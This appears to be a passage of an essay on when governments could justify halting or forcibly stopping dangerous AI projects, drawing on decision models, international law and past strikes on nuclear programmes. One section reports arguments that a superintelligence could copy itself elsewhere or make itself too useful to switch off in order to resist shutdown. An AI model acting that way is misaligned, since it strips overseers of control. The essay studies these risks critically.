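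Sometimes the lack of alternatives is the defender's own fault. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a victim destroys his stun gun during an attack and then shoots the attacker because he has nothing else left. A government would be in a similar position if it refused for years to regulate AI and then said that only force could stop a dangerous project. Jonas Haeg argues that such past choices make force harder to justify against someone who is not to blame, but not against a culpable attacker. If he is right, the government would find it hardest to justify force against a developer that had in good faith followed the few rules it was given.

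## Why should closeness to completion matter?

Suppose two AI projects would each carry a ten percent risk of catastrophe if completed. One developer has only a business plan and an empty warehouse, while the other expects to finish next month. Many people would accept measures against the second developer that they would reject against the first, even though the completed projects would be equally dangerous.

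Closeness to completion matters partly because the developer with the warehouse may never finish. Ambitious projects often run out of money or change direction, and stopping one that would have failed anyway prevents nothing. In the threshold formula, a higher chance of completion lowers the threshold in proportion. If that chance rises from 10 to 80 percent, an outsider can justify the same intervention when the risk of catastrophe on completion is an eighth as large. This reduction applies to harms that the intervention causes whether or not the developer would have finished, such as injuries and legal bills, but not to the lost benefits of a safe AI.

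Closeness also changes which options remain. With three years left, a government can pass a law or negotiate with other countries, but with three weeks left it may have only a court order and force, which makes it easier to argue that force is necessary. But whatever it tries that late is less likely to work. People can copy the files of a nearly finished model and take them abroad, which they can't do with a half-built data centre. A developer weeks from finishing can also respond to a threat by speeding up.

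The developer's commitment matters too. Someone who is only planning a project may still change his mind, and using force at that stage would hold him responsible for a choice he hasn't made. Once he has spent billions and announced a date, he is much less likely to change it. Even then, he is committed to finishing the project, not to hurting anyone, unlike a general massing troops at a border.

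Outsiders also usually know more about the danger by then, because there is a system to test.

### Better evidence, less control

People tend to learn how dangerous a technology is while they are losing the power to do anything about it. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary that by the time the need for change is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

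*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for strong intervention can get weaker over time, even as the information gets better. It gives the example of closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread, when nobody yet knows how deadly it is. By the time everybody knows, closing them may achieve little.

Slow institutions make the dilemma worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a "pacing problem", in which legal institutions can't keep up with technological change. If a parliament needs nine months to pass a law, it has to decide nine months before the law would be too late to help, using the evidence available then. But hurrying also has risks. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, notes that some early attempts to regulate cyber activities went too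 far.

Some sceptics about extinction risk think people's control over AI won't decline much. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, they argue, people would have to build it, automate the economy it depends on, give it access to dangerous weapons and fail to turn it off, and they could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and switch it off. He has since become more worried, mainly about malicious use.

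Swoboda and colleagues reply that the late checkpoints are unreliable. A superintelligence would expect people to try to shut it down, and could copy itself elsewhere or make itself too useful to switch off. The early checkpoint, before anyone builds a superintelligence, is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. AI models have developed abilities that their developers did not expect, and methods for looking inside a model can give plausible but misleading explanations. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined.

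Their reply is convincing about a fully fledged superintelligence. It applies less to the period just before, when a system may show signs of danger but can't yet resist its operators. That period may offer the best combination of evidence and control, but nobody knows how long it will last, or whether it will happen at all.

### Acting early or waiting for a test

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a project is dangerous, meaning that it will certainly cause a catastrophe if the developer finishes it. Otherwise it is safe. The government can order a halt now, which would work 90 percent of the time, or wait until there is a system to test. The test catches 80 percent of dangerous projects but wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, and a halt at that stage works only half the time. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the developer finishes unless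 somebody stops it, that no other project replaces a halted one, and that trying to halt a project doesn't backfire.

If the government acts early, a catastrophe happens only if the project is dangerous and the halt fails, a 1 percent chance (0.1 × 0.1). But the government also has an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of stopping a safe project. If it waits, it has a 4 percent chance (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5) of detecting and stopping a dangerous project, which leaves a 6 percent risk of catastrophe. Its chance of stopping a safe project falls to 4.5 percent (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5).

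| Policy | Catastrophe, if 10% likely to be dangerous | Safe project stopped | Catastrophe, if 1% likely to be dangerous | Safe project stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 10% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Halt early | 1% | 81% | 0.1% | 89.1% |
| Wait, test, and halt if the test raises an alarm | 6% | 4.5% | 0.6% | 4.95% |

Compared with waiting, the early halt lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of losing a safe project by 76.5 points. Waiting is therefore better unless a catastrophe is more than about 15 times (76.5 / 5) as bad as losing a safe project. If the project is only one percent likely to be dangerous, that threshold rises to about 168 times.

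People who agree on these probabilities can still disagree about what to do. Someone who accepts the 97 percent threshold from Bostrom's simplest model shouldn't halt the project even after an alarm, because the alarm only raises the probability of danger from 10 to about 47 percent. But counting future generations, as in the example that lowered his threshold to about 3 percent, makes a catastrophe about 29 times as bad as losing the project. The government should then halt early if the probability of danger is 10 percent, and wait if it is 1 percent.

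With these figures, a government that wants to wait would gain more from keeping the ability to stop a project late than from perfecting the late test. If the test were perfect, waiting would be better up to a ratio of about 20 instead of 15. If the test stayed the same but a late halt worked as reliably as an early one, that limit would rise to about 40. Collingridge similarly didn't think his dilemma was hopeless, and favoured measures that people could adapt as evidence came in. In this case that might mean passing a law early that gives a regulator the power to order a halt later.

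### A pause instead of a permanent halt

So far, we have assumed that an early halt is permanent. A pause loses much less if the project turns out to be safe, but it reduces the danger only if people use the time well.

Suppose the government orders a one-year pause. The order also works 90 percent of the time, and if it fails, the government gets no second chance. A year's delay reduces a safe project's value by five percent. If the pause works, the government uses the year to raise a late halt's chance of working from 50 to 90 percent. Then it lets the project resume and tests the system as before.

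The risk of catastrophe is then about 3.5 percent. The government stops a safe project for good 7.3 percent of the time, and the delay to the other safe projects does as much harm as stopping another 3.7 percent of them, so the combined harm equals losing a safe project 11 percent of the time. The pause is better than waiting if a catastrophe is more than about 2.6 times as bad as losing a safe project, and better than a permanent halt if it is less than about 28 times as bad. If the project is one percent likely to be dangerous, these limits rise to about 29 and 306.

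The pause therefore suits people who care more about catastrophe than about the benefits of AI, but not overwhelmingly more. It is worthwhile only if the late test or the late halt improves during the year. Otherwise, the government has delayed the project without reducing the danger.

A pause can also bring other developers closer to completion. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's views, a moratorium could leave many developers just below the forbidden threshold, ready to race as soon as it ends. A government that paused one leading developer might then face ten that are all weeks from finishing.

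### When a pause does the most good

In the examples above, waiting is dangerous because a late halt often fails. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives another reason to act early, which applies even if the developer always obeys. His model separates the danger of running the current AI system, which adds up month by month, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger for every later system, so a month of research makes more systems safer if it is done early. An early system is also fairly safe to keep running while the research goes on.

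Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says they illustrate the group's judgments and are not his own estimates. In his example, going from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Three quarters of that risk falls in the last three months. A year-long pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, reduces the risk to 15 percent. Later pauses are less useful. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause after about month 16 does more harm than good, because the system is already dangerous to run and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

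Early research might be less useful than this suggests, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and lessons from weak models may not carry over to strong ones. Gan tests a version in which research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what people learn at the start no longer applies by then. The best time to pause moves to about month nine, but pausing then instead of at the start lowers the risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent. Neither change alone makes it worth waiting long.

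Bostrom expects waiting to bring much more safety progress once the AI system exists than before. Until then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then much slower gains. He therefore advises hurrying to build the system and then pausing before launch. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts some months or a few years.

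The two models differ mainly on whether a finished system is dangerous before launch. In Bostrom's, the AI can cause a catastrophe only when somebody launches it, so the only harm from delaying launch is that people keep dying of ordinary causes. In Gan's full-speed scenario, merely running the finished system for a month carries about a 45 percent risk of catastrophe. Anyone who wants to pause at the last moment is therefore assuming that people can study a very capable system without losing control of it.

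Waiting to halt a project also depends on someone being willing to pause it later. Bostrom hopes that company leaders or policymakers will make careful decisions at that stage. An outsider who decides against an early halt because they are sure the developer will pause before launch has few options left if the developer doesn't.

Late tests may also be less informative than the one in the worked example. In another of Bostrom's models, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a ten percent risk would pass 90 percent of the time, and one with a one percent risk would pass 99 percent of the time. If the tests were independent and the system didn't change, it would take about 24 passes in a row to increase tenfold the odds that the risk is one percent rather than ten. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they are little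 help to a government whose decision depends on whether the risk is one percent or ten.

He sensibly concludes from this that one should choose a rule for responding to evidence instead of a date. A government could commit to letting a project continue while its systems keep passing tests, and to halting it after repeated failures. The rule is only useful if the government can still enforce it when the results arrive.

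### Imminence in international law

Lawyers have long treated the closeness of a threat as a limit on when force may be used. Their usual starting point is the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. In 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed it. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later insisted that Britain could justify this only by a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

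Hardly any AI project would meet that test. If outsiders have known about a project for months, they have had time to deliberate, and they probably still have a choice of means. The test would allow force only at the very end of a project, when force might no longer work.

Some states and scholars have therefore dropped the idea that an imminent attack has to be near in time. They hold that a state may use force in its "last window of opportunity" to prevent an attack, however far off the attack may be. Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) attributes this view to a few states and a number of Western scholars, and argues that it isn't the law and shouldn't be. Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* disagrees, arguing that force can become necessary before an attack is formally imminent, especially when the other state is making itself immune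 to any later response.

The last-window view makes sense of the worked example, where a late halt is only about half as likely to succeed as an early one. But it oddly gives a weak state the right to attack earlier than a strong one, because the weak state loses its chance to stop a distant project sooner. Each state also judges for itself when its window is closing, and a frightened government can easily believe month after month that this is its last chance.

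Supporters of the last-window view also don't specify how likely the attack has to be, because they are thinking of an enemy who means to attack. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer allows some first strikes before an attack is imminent, but only if the enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing to do it, and waiting would greatly increase the danger. A reckless developer may make waiting that dangerous without intending any harm. Under the UN Charter, self-defence is a response to an armed attack, and building a dangerous machine is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

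A better legal comparison is the dispute over the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros dams, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, arguing that the dams threatened its drinking water and the river's ecology. In its 1997 judgment, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state may sometimes break its obligations in order to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The judges said that a peril isn't imminent just because it is possible, but that one in the distant future can count as imminent if it is already clear that its coming is "certain and inevitable". Hungary lost on this point because the judges found that the dangers it feared had been too uncertain in 1989 and that it had had other ways to deal with them.

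The Court was thus willing to consider a harm that was distant in time, but only if it was nearly certain. A catastrophe with a ten percent chance of happening is far from certain. A government might answer that the relevant harm is exposure to the risk, which is certain once the developer finishes. The judges didn't consider that argument, and it would justify too much, since Hungary could have said the same about its water supply.

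The UN's International Law Commission was slightly less strict in 2001. In its view, some uncertainty about the future doesn't rule out a plea of necessity, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. But the plea can't excuse aggression. It might protect a government that broke an investment treaty by closing a foreign-owned laboratory on its own territory, but not one that bombed a laboratory abroad.

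### Dangerous proximity

American criminal law sometimes uses a sliding scale to decide when preparing a crime becomes a punishable attempt. In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the Supreme Court, explained that a man who buys matches to burn a haystack hasn't yet attempted arson, because he may well change his mind, but he has once he lights a match beside it. Holmes thought the line depended on how near the danger was, how great the harm would be and how much people feared it.

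Holmes applied the idea as a Massachusetts judge in 1897, in the case of a man who had put rat poison on another man's cup. He wrote that because the crime was so serious, liability could begin further from success than for a lighter crime. In a 1912 dissent he summed up the requirement as "dangerous proximity to success".

Holmes's test resembles expected-value reasoning, because the graver the crime, the less close to completion it has to be. If a planned murder justifies action earlier than a planned theft does, a project that might kill everyone seems to justify it earlier still. But unlike the man with the poison, a developer doesn't want to hurt anyone. The law of attempts normally requires an intention to commit the crime, so Holmes's test supports the idea of a sliding scale but doesn't establish where a developer falls on it.

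A 1927 New York case suggests that different measures should have different cut-offs for closeness to completion. Four men drove around the city looking for a clerk whose payroll they planned to steal, and police arrested them before they found him. The state's highest court reversed the conviction of one of them, Charles Rizzo, because the men hadn't come dangerously near to robbing anyone. Yet the judges praised the police for preventing a serious crime. Rizzo could be stopped before he had done enough to be punished for attempted robbery. Similarly, a regulator might order an inspection of an AI project years before anyone could justify seizing its computers.

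A sliding scale also needs a minimum closeness to completion, below which no harm is grave enough to justify force. Without one, extinction is so grave that buying a few computer chips could justify force. This is the fanaticism problem again, but here the probability is tiny because so many steps remain.

### The first-strike window

In *The Artilect War* (2008), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis took this kind of reasoning to its conclusion. He predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build "artilects", his word for machines with godlike intelligence. "Cosmists" would want to build them and "Terrans" would want to stop them. The Terrans would realise that they had to launch a "first strike" before the artilects were finished, because finished artilects would easily defeat them. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the lives of billions.

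De Garis expected the Cosmists to read the Terrans' arguments, anticipate a first strike, and prepare weapons of their own. The strike would then start a war that killed billions of people, a death toll on the scale the Terrans feared from the artilects.

This is a weak forecast. He gets the death toll partly by extending a graph of deaths in major wars since Napoleon to the late twenty-first century. He also says only that artilects might turn on people, without giving a probability. But his story shows a problem with any policy of striking before a window closes, because the other side can respond to the policy before anyone strikes.

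In the worked example, suppose the developer learns that the government plans to test late and halt if necessary, and hides enough of its work to cut the chance of a successful late halt from 50 to 25 percent. Waiting then leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 6 percent, and halting early becomes the better choice if a catastrophe is about 11 times as bad as losing a safe project, down from 15. If the developer expects the government to reason this way, it has a motive to hide its work even sooner, which gives the government a motive to act on even less evidence. Both can end up acting very early although neither has learned anything new about the danger.

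An early deadline gives the developer some reason to cooperate if a safe project can meet it by passing a test. But if the government announces that it will attack before the project reaches a certain stage, the developer has a strong reason to hide that stage or get past it quickly.

### Are later failures worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) use an analogy to argue that making AI safer may increase the danger. A rock climber is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They think AI may be similar. If a serious failure is certain sooner or later, and failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, then a safety measure that postpones the first failure makes that failure worse.

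If they are right, a government should worry about measures that only postpone trouble. A regulator who makes a developer fix each small fault may help the project reach the stage where its first big fault is fatal. Stopping the project would avoid this, and they mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible conclusion.

One reply that Cappelen and colleagues consider comes from optimists, who deny that failure is certain because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that preventing harm takes far more precision than causing it. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, one bad moment late in development could be disastrous. These are reasons for pessimism, but they don't establish that failure is certain, so someone who thinks a project has a 90 percent chance of being safe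 can still reject that premise.

The argument doesn't strictly need certainty, though. If a small early failure killed 10,000 people and ended AI development for good, that would be far less bad than a ten percent risk of extinction. The more doubtful assumption is that an early failure would end development. A climber who breaks her ankle at four feet has to stop, but a developer whose system causes an accident may fix the fault and continue, and the larger risk would then remain.

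In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it means the first attack is the larger one on the town, but of course you should still save it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that in a more realistic case, the destruction of the village might prompt the town to protect itself. But losing the village would save lives on average only if it raised the town's chance of survival by more than one in fifteen. Nobody knows whether a small AI disaster would have that much effect on policy, and letting one happen on purpose would sacrifice its victims for a benefit that might never come.

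The argument also depends on how close the project is to completion. In a footnote, they concede that once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse. They doubt that the harm from AI has a similar limit, because an AI might do worse things than kill everyone. But if extinction is the worst outcome, postponing failure no longer increases the harm once a project is close enough to completion to cause extinction. It then makes sense to hand the climber the chalk, because that gives someone time to get her down.

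## What happened when states attacked unfinished nuclear programmes?

No government is known to have attacked another country's AI project, but many have had to decide how close to a nuclear weapon they would let a rival get. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. At other times, governments seriously considered an attack and decided against it. These cases are the best record of what governments consider too close, and of whether attacking made them safer.

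### Attacking on suspicion

Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), model a state that is trying to build nuclear weapons and a rival that watches it. The builder must complete two stages of development, and how long each takes depends partly on luck. In each period, say a year, the rival either attacks or tolerates the programme until the next. In some years the rival receives an accurate report of the programme's stage, and in others it learns nothing.

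If the watcher learns that the programme is in its second stage, it attacks at once, provided a war is worth the cost. Let p be its chance of winning a war now and pₙ its chance once the builder has the bomb. Let a and b be the costs of war to the watcher and the builder, as shares of whatever they are quarrelling over. Let λ be the yearly chance that a second-stage programme succeeds, and δ the weight both sides give to next year compared with this one. Attacking pays if

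λ · δ/(1−δ) · (p − pₙ − a − b) > 1 − p + a.

The left side is what the watcher stands to lose later by waiting, and the right side is what it gives up this year by fighting. In one simulation, Bas and Coe set p at 0.9, pₙ at 0.55, a at 0.05, b at 0.01 and δ at 0.9. With those values, the watcher should attack if λ is above about 6 percent. If the war does the watcher twice as much harm, the threshold rises to about 9 percent.

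Usually the watcher doesn't know which stage the programme is in, and its suspicion grows with every year without news. Suppose a programme has a 20 percent chance each year of reaching the second stage, and then a 10 percent chance each year of producing a bomb. The watcher should think it 18 percent likely that the programme is in the second stage after one year without news, 32 percent after two years, and 52 percent after four. At some point waiting seems more dangerous than war, and the watcher attacks although it has learned nothing new. If it attacks after four years, there is a 48 percent chance that the programme is still in the first stage. Bas and Coe call an attack at that stage a mistaken war, even though the watcher reasoned correctly from what it knew.

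In the model, mistaken wars are more likely when a bomb would shift the balance of power further or when war would do the watcher less harm, because the watcher then waits less time before attacking. Better intelligence makes them rarer. The chance of four years in a row without a report is 41 percent if the watcher has a 20 percent chance of getting one each year, and 6 percent if that chance is 50 percent. Better intelligence can also help the builder, since a report that the programme is still rudimentary reassures the watcher and gives the builder more time. Faster progress can make the builder less likely to get the bomb, because the watcher may attack much sooner.

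In the model, a war settles the dispute for good. This assumption limits how well the model applies to air strikes, because a state whose reactor has been bombed can try again.

Bas and Coe tested their model on 22 nuclear programmes or phases of programmes, and counted one as nearing success if intelligence estimates put the bomb as little as four years away. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, the likelihood of a preventive attack in peacetime was about 6 percent when a programme was that close and 1.9 percent when it wasn't. Governments were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider attacking a programme that was nearing success. Closeness therefore increased the likelihood of considering an attack more than the likelihood of carrying one out, and governments usually didn't attack even when a rival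 was nearly finished.

These percentages rest on very few attacks. Bas and Coe had intelligence estimates only from the United States, so they had to assume that other potential attackers made roughly the same estimates. The two best-known peacetime strikes are Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but Bas and Coe count neither country as nearing success, and neither had finished its reactor.

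### Whom states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) asked which programmes states attack, whereas Bas and Coe mainly ask when states attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically what made states more likely to do either. They included wartime attacks, such as those on German facilities in the Second World War, as well as surprise attacks in peacetime, as they explain on the politics site Good Authority.

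Fuhrmann and Kreps found that three things predicted that a state would attack or consider attacking: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the country building the weapon, and divergent foreign policy interests. A later team re-ran the analysis of violent conflict with the same data and code and got the same result, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases. In a separate comparison of many countries, Sobek, Foster and Robison reached the related conclusion that nuclear weapons programmes tempt states to settle old grievances by force before the weapons are ready.

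Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) concluded in an earlier version of their paper that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deters attackers. Some cases suggest otherwise. According to Fuhrmann, India called off an attack on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because officials feared international condemnation. Perhaps such fears don't keep leaders from planning an attack but do stop some of them at the last moment.

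### Four decisions

| Decision | How near was a bomb? | What had governments tried first? | Legal justification | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | several years away at least | diplomatic pressure | self-defence | a covert weapons programme |
| The United States does not bomb North Korea, 1994 | months away, or already built | inspections and the threat of sanctions | none needed | a freeze of about eight years, then a nuclear test in 2006 |
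| Israel bombs Syria's reactor, 2007 | years away | an appeal to the United States to act | none given at the time | no known second reactor |
| Israel and the United States bomb Iran, June 2025 | between months and three years away | a nuclear deal in 2015 and new talks in 2025 | self-defence | inspectors lose track of the uranium, and a second war begins in 2026 |

States attacked the two programmes furthest from a bomb but not the one that was probably closest. We would expect the opposite if governments simply waited until a rival had almost finished.

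### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France, officially for peaceful research. Israel first tried to delay the project through diplomacy, according to the thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*. In June 1981 it bombed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. Israel claimed self-defence, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

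The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the Osiraq reactor was not well equipped to make plutonium for a bomb. Based on his work, Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012) estimates that Iraq would have needed several more years, perhaps until well into the 1990s, to make enough for one bomb, even if nobody had caught it. Iraq had not started designing a weapon, French technicians worked at the site, and international inspectors visited regularly.

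The reactor, however, was close to starting up. Israel's "last window of opportunity" argument was that bombing it after start-up would spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so the chance to attack would run out long before Iraq had a bomb.

People still disagree about whether the attack worked. The political science blog Duck of Minerva contrasts Reiter's view with a popular one, that the attack permanently ended Saddam's nuclear ambitions. A more modest claim is that it kept Iraq from getting a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, but Reiter doubts that too.

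Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor caused Iraq to start a covert nuclear weapons programme, which it hadn't had before, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The covert programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons.

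This doesn't prove that bombing Osirak did more harm than good. Saddam might have started a weapons programme in the 1980s anyway, and with the reactor intact he would have had another way to get plutonium. But anyone who calls the attack a success has to account for the Gulf War, which was caused by Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, not its nuclear programme. Bas and Coe assume that Iraq would have acquired nuclear weapons without that war. If they and Braut-Hegghammer are right, Israel destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit, Iraq replaced it with a larger hidden programme, and only the war stopped that programme from producing weapons. The attack would then be a clear case of backfire, in which the same developer, rather than a rival, built the replacement.

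### North Korea, 1994

North Korea was much closer to a bomb in 1994 than Iraq had been in 1981. American intelligence thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and that spring it removed reactor fuel containing enough for several more. The year before, after international inspectors found irregularities and asked for wider powers, North Korea had announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

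William Perry, then the American Secretary of Defense, later said that the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop" North Korea's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann reports that it held back partly because officials thought a war would do too much harm. Seoul, the South Korean capital, is within range of North Korean artillery. In the Bas–Coe formula, the harm from a war can outweigh even a very high chance that the rival is about to succeed.

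Instead, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted until the agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. According to Bas and Coe, American intelligence believed by 2001 that North Korea had already obtained a bomb in the mid-1990s. If that belief was correct, the deal came too late to prevent the first bomb and only limited how many followed. An attack in 1994 might also have been too late, because destroying the reactor would not have destroyed any plutonium already held elsewhere.

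In separate work on non-proliferation deals, Bas and Coe argue that a deal is most likely either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. The government trying to stop the programme can enforce a late deal by threatening immediate war, but it has to offer more. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep building. So a government that waits until a programme is nearly finished and then makes a generous offer gives other states a reason to bring their own programmes to that point.

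The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s. It chose not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. India did not attack Pakistan's programme either. China, Pakistan and North Korea have never used a nuclear weapon in war. This suggests that a finished programme is often less disastrous than its enemies fear. But the lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk was low, as it is with forecasts of extinction.

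### Syria, 2007

In 2007, Israel found out that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir that the strike would have been easy militarily, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback". His intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Olmert would not wait, and in September Israel destroyed the reactor before it had begun to operate.

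Israel didn't publicly admit the attack until 2018, so at the time it offered no legal defence. Syria bulldozed what was left of the site. Few governments protested, and Fuhrmann notes that some observers took this as a sign that other governments were secretly pleased.

Syria is the strongest example in favour of attacking early. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each depended on a single main facility when Israel attacked them, and neither was about to build a bomb. Bush and Olmert therefore faced the Collingridge dilemma. They had much the same information about the reactor, but Olmert's priority was to act while an attack was likely to work, whereas Bush was more concerned about the lack of evidence of what Syria intended.

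It is less clear why Syria didn't respond as Iraq had. Israel's silence may have made it easier for the Syrian government to do nothing. Syria also depended heavily on North Korean help, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war. Nobody can say whether it would have tried again without the war.

### Iran, 2025–2026

Israel attacked Iran's many nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States joined in. By then Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, meaning that 60 percent of it was the type of uranium bombs need. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, but reaching 60 percent takes much more work than going from 60 to 90. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had warned that the stockpile could in theory supply as many as ten bombs, according to Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

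How close Iran was to a bomb depended on what counted as finishing one. It could probably have enriched enough uranium for one bomb within weeks. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said it could have a weapon within a few months or a year. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and some American officials thought it would need up to three years to make one it could deliver to a target.

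A 2015 agreement had limited Iran's enrichment, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again two days after Israel's attack began. Israel presented the attack as its last chance to stop a state that wanted to destroy it, and the United States told the Security Council that it was defending an ally. Over twelve days, the attacks killed about a thousand people in Iran, and Iran's retaliation killed about thirty in Israel.

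President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes, but Iran then shut them out of the bombed sites, so they could not check his claim. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and Trump again said the aim was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the heaviest fighting wound down in April but that there was still no agreement in mid-November.

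The IAEA cannot locate the 440.9 kilograms or another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. It also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council. Iran says it won't let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war ends permanently, and a former senior official has suggested enriching uranium to 90 percent for propulsion systems. Gulf News finds no verified evidence that Iran has used the inspectors' absence to move towards a bomb.

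Seventeen months after the first attack, Iran does not appear to have a nuclear weapon. The attacks may be the reason, or Iran may never have decided to build one. The attacks also left other governments with less information about its programme. In the Bas–Coe model, a state that stops receiving reports about a rival's programme becomes more suspicious every year, whatever the rival is doing. Bombing can therefore delay a programme and also make a later, mistaken war more likely.

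An attack can also lead a government to believe that inspections result in bombing, which gives it a reason to refuse them even if it has nothing to hide. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and The Business Times notes that military action followed the agency's findings both times. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a weapons programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. That fits Iraq after 1981 well, but it is too early to tell whether it fits Iran.

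### Where the comparison with AI fails

Even in Iran, inspectors know what they are looking for. Bombs need certain materials, physicists know roughly how much, and a builder has to pass recognisable milestones to get them. Researchers don't agree on what an AI system would need in order to cause a catastrophe, so a government with full access to a project might still be unable to tell whether it was four months or four years from completion. The accurate reports assumed in the model may not exist for AI. If so, a government that attacked AI projects on suspicion would make more mistakes than the attackers of nuclear programmes did.

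The harm feared from AI is also different. Israel worried about what Saddam Hussein would choose to do with a bomb, but the owner of a finished bomb can still be deterred, as the United States has deterred North Korea. If completing an AI project accidentally caused extinction, nobody could respond afterwards. This strengthens the case for acting before completion. The scale of the harm does too, because none of the governments in these four cases thought that a single finished programme would end humanity.

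But an accident of this kind would also kill the developer, so an AI company or government has a reason to share its rivals' fear of a system that nobody can control, whereas Saddam had no reason to share Israel's fear of an Iraqi bomb. Good evidence of the danger might therefore persuade the developer to stop. It won't help with a developer who already accepts a ten percent risk and carries on, but where the disagreement is about facts, outsiders can try persuasion, a peaceful option that Israel lacked.

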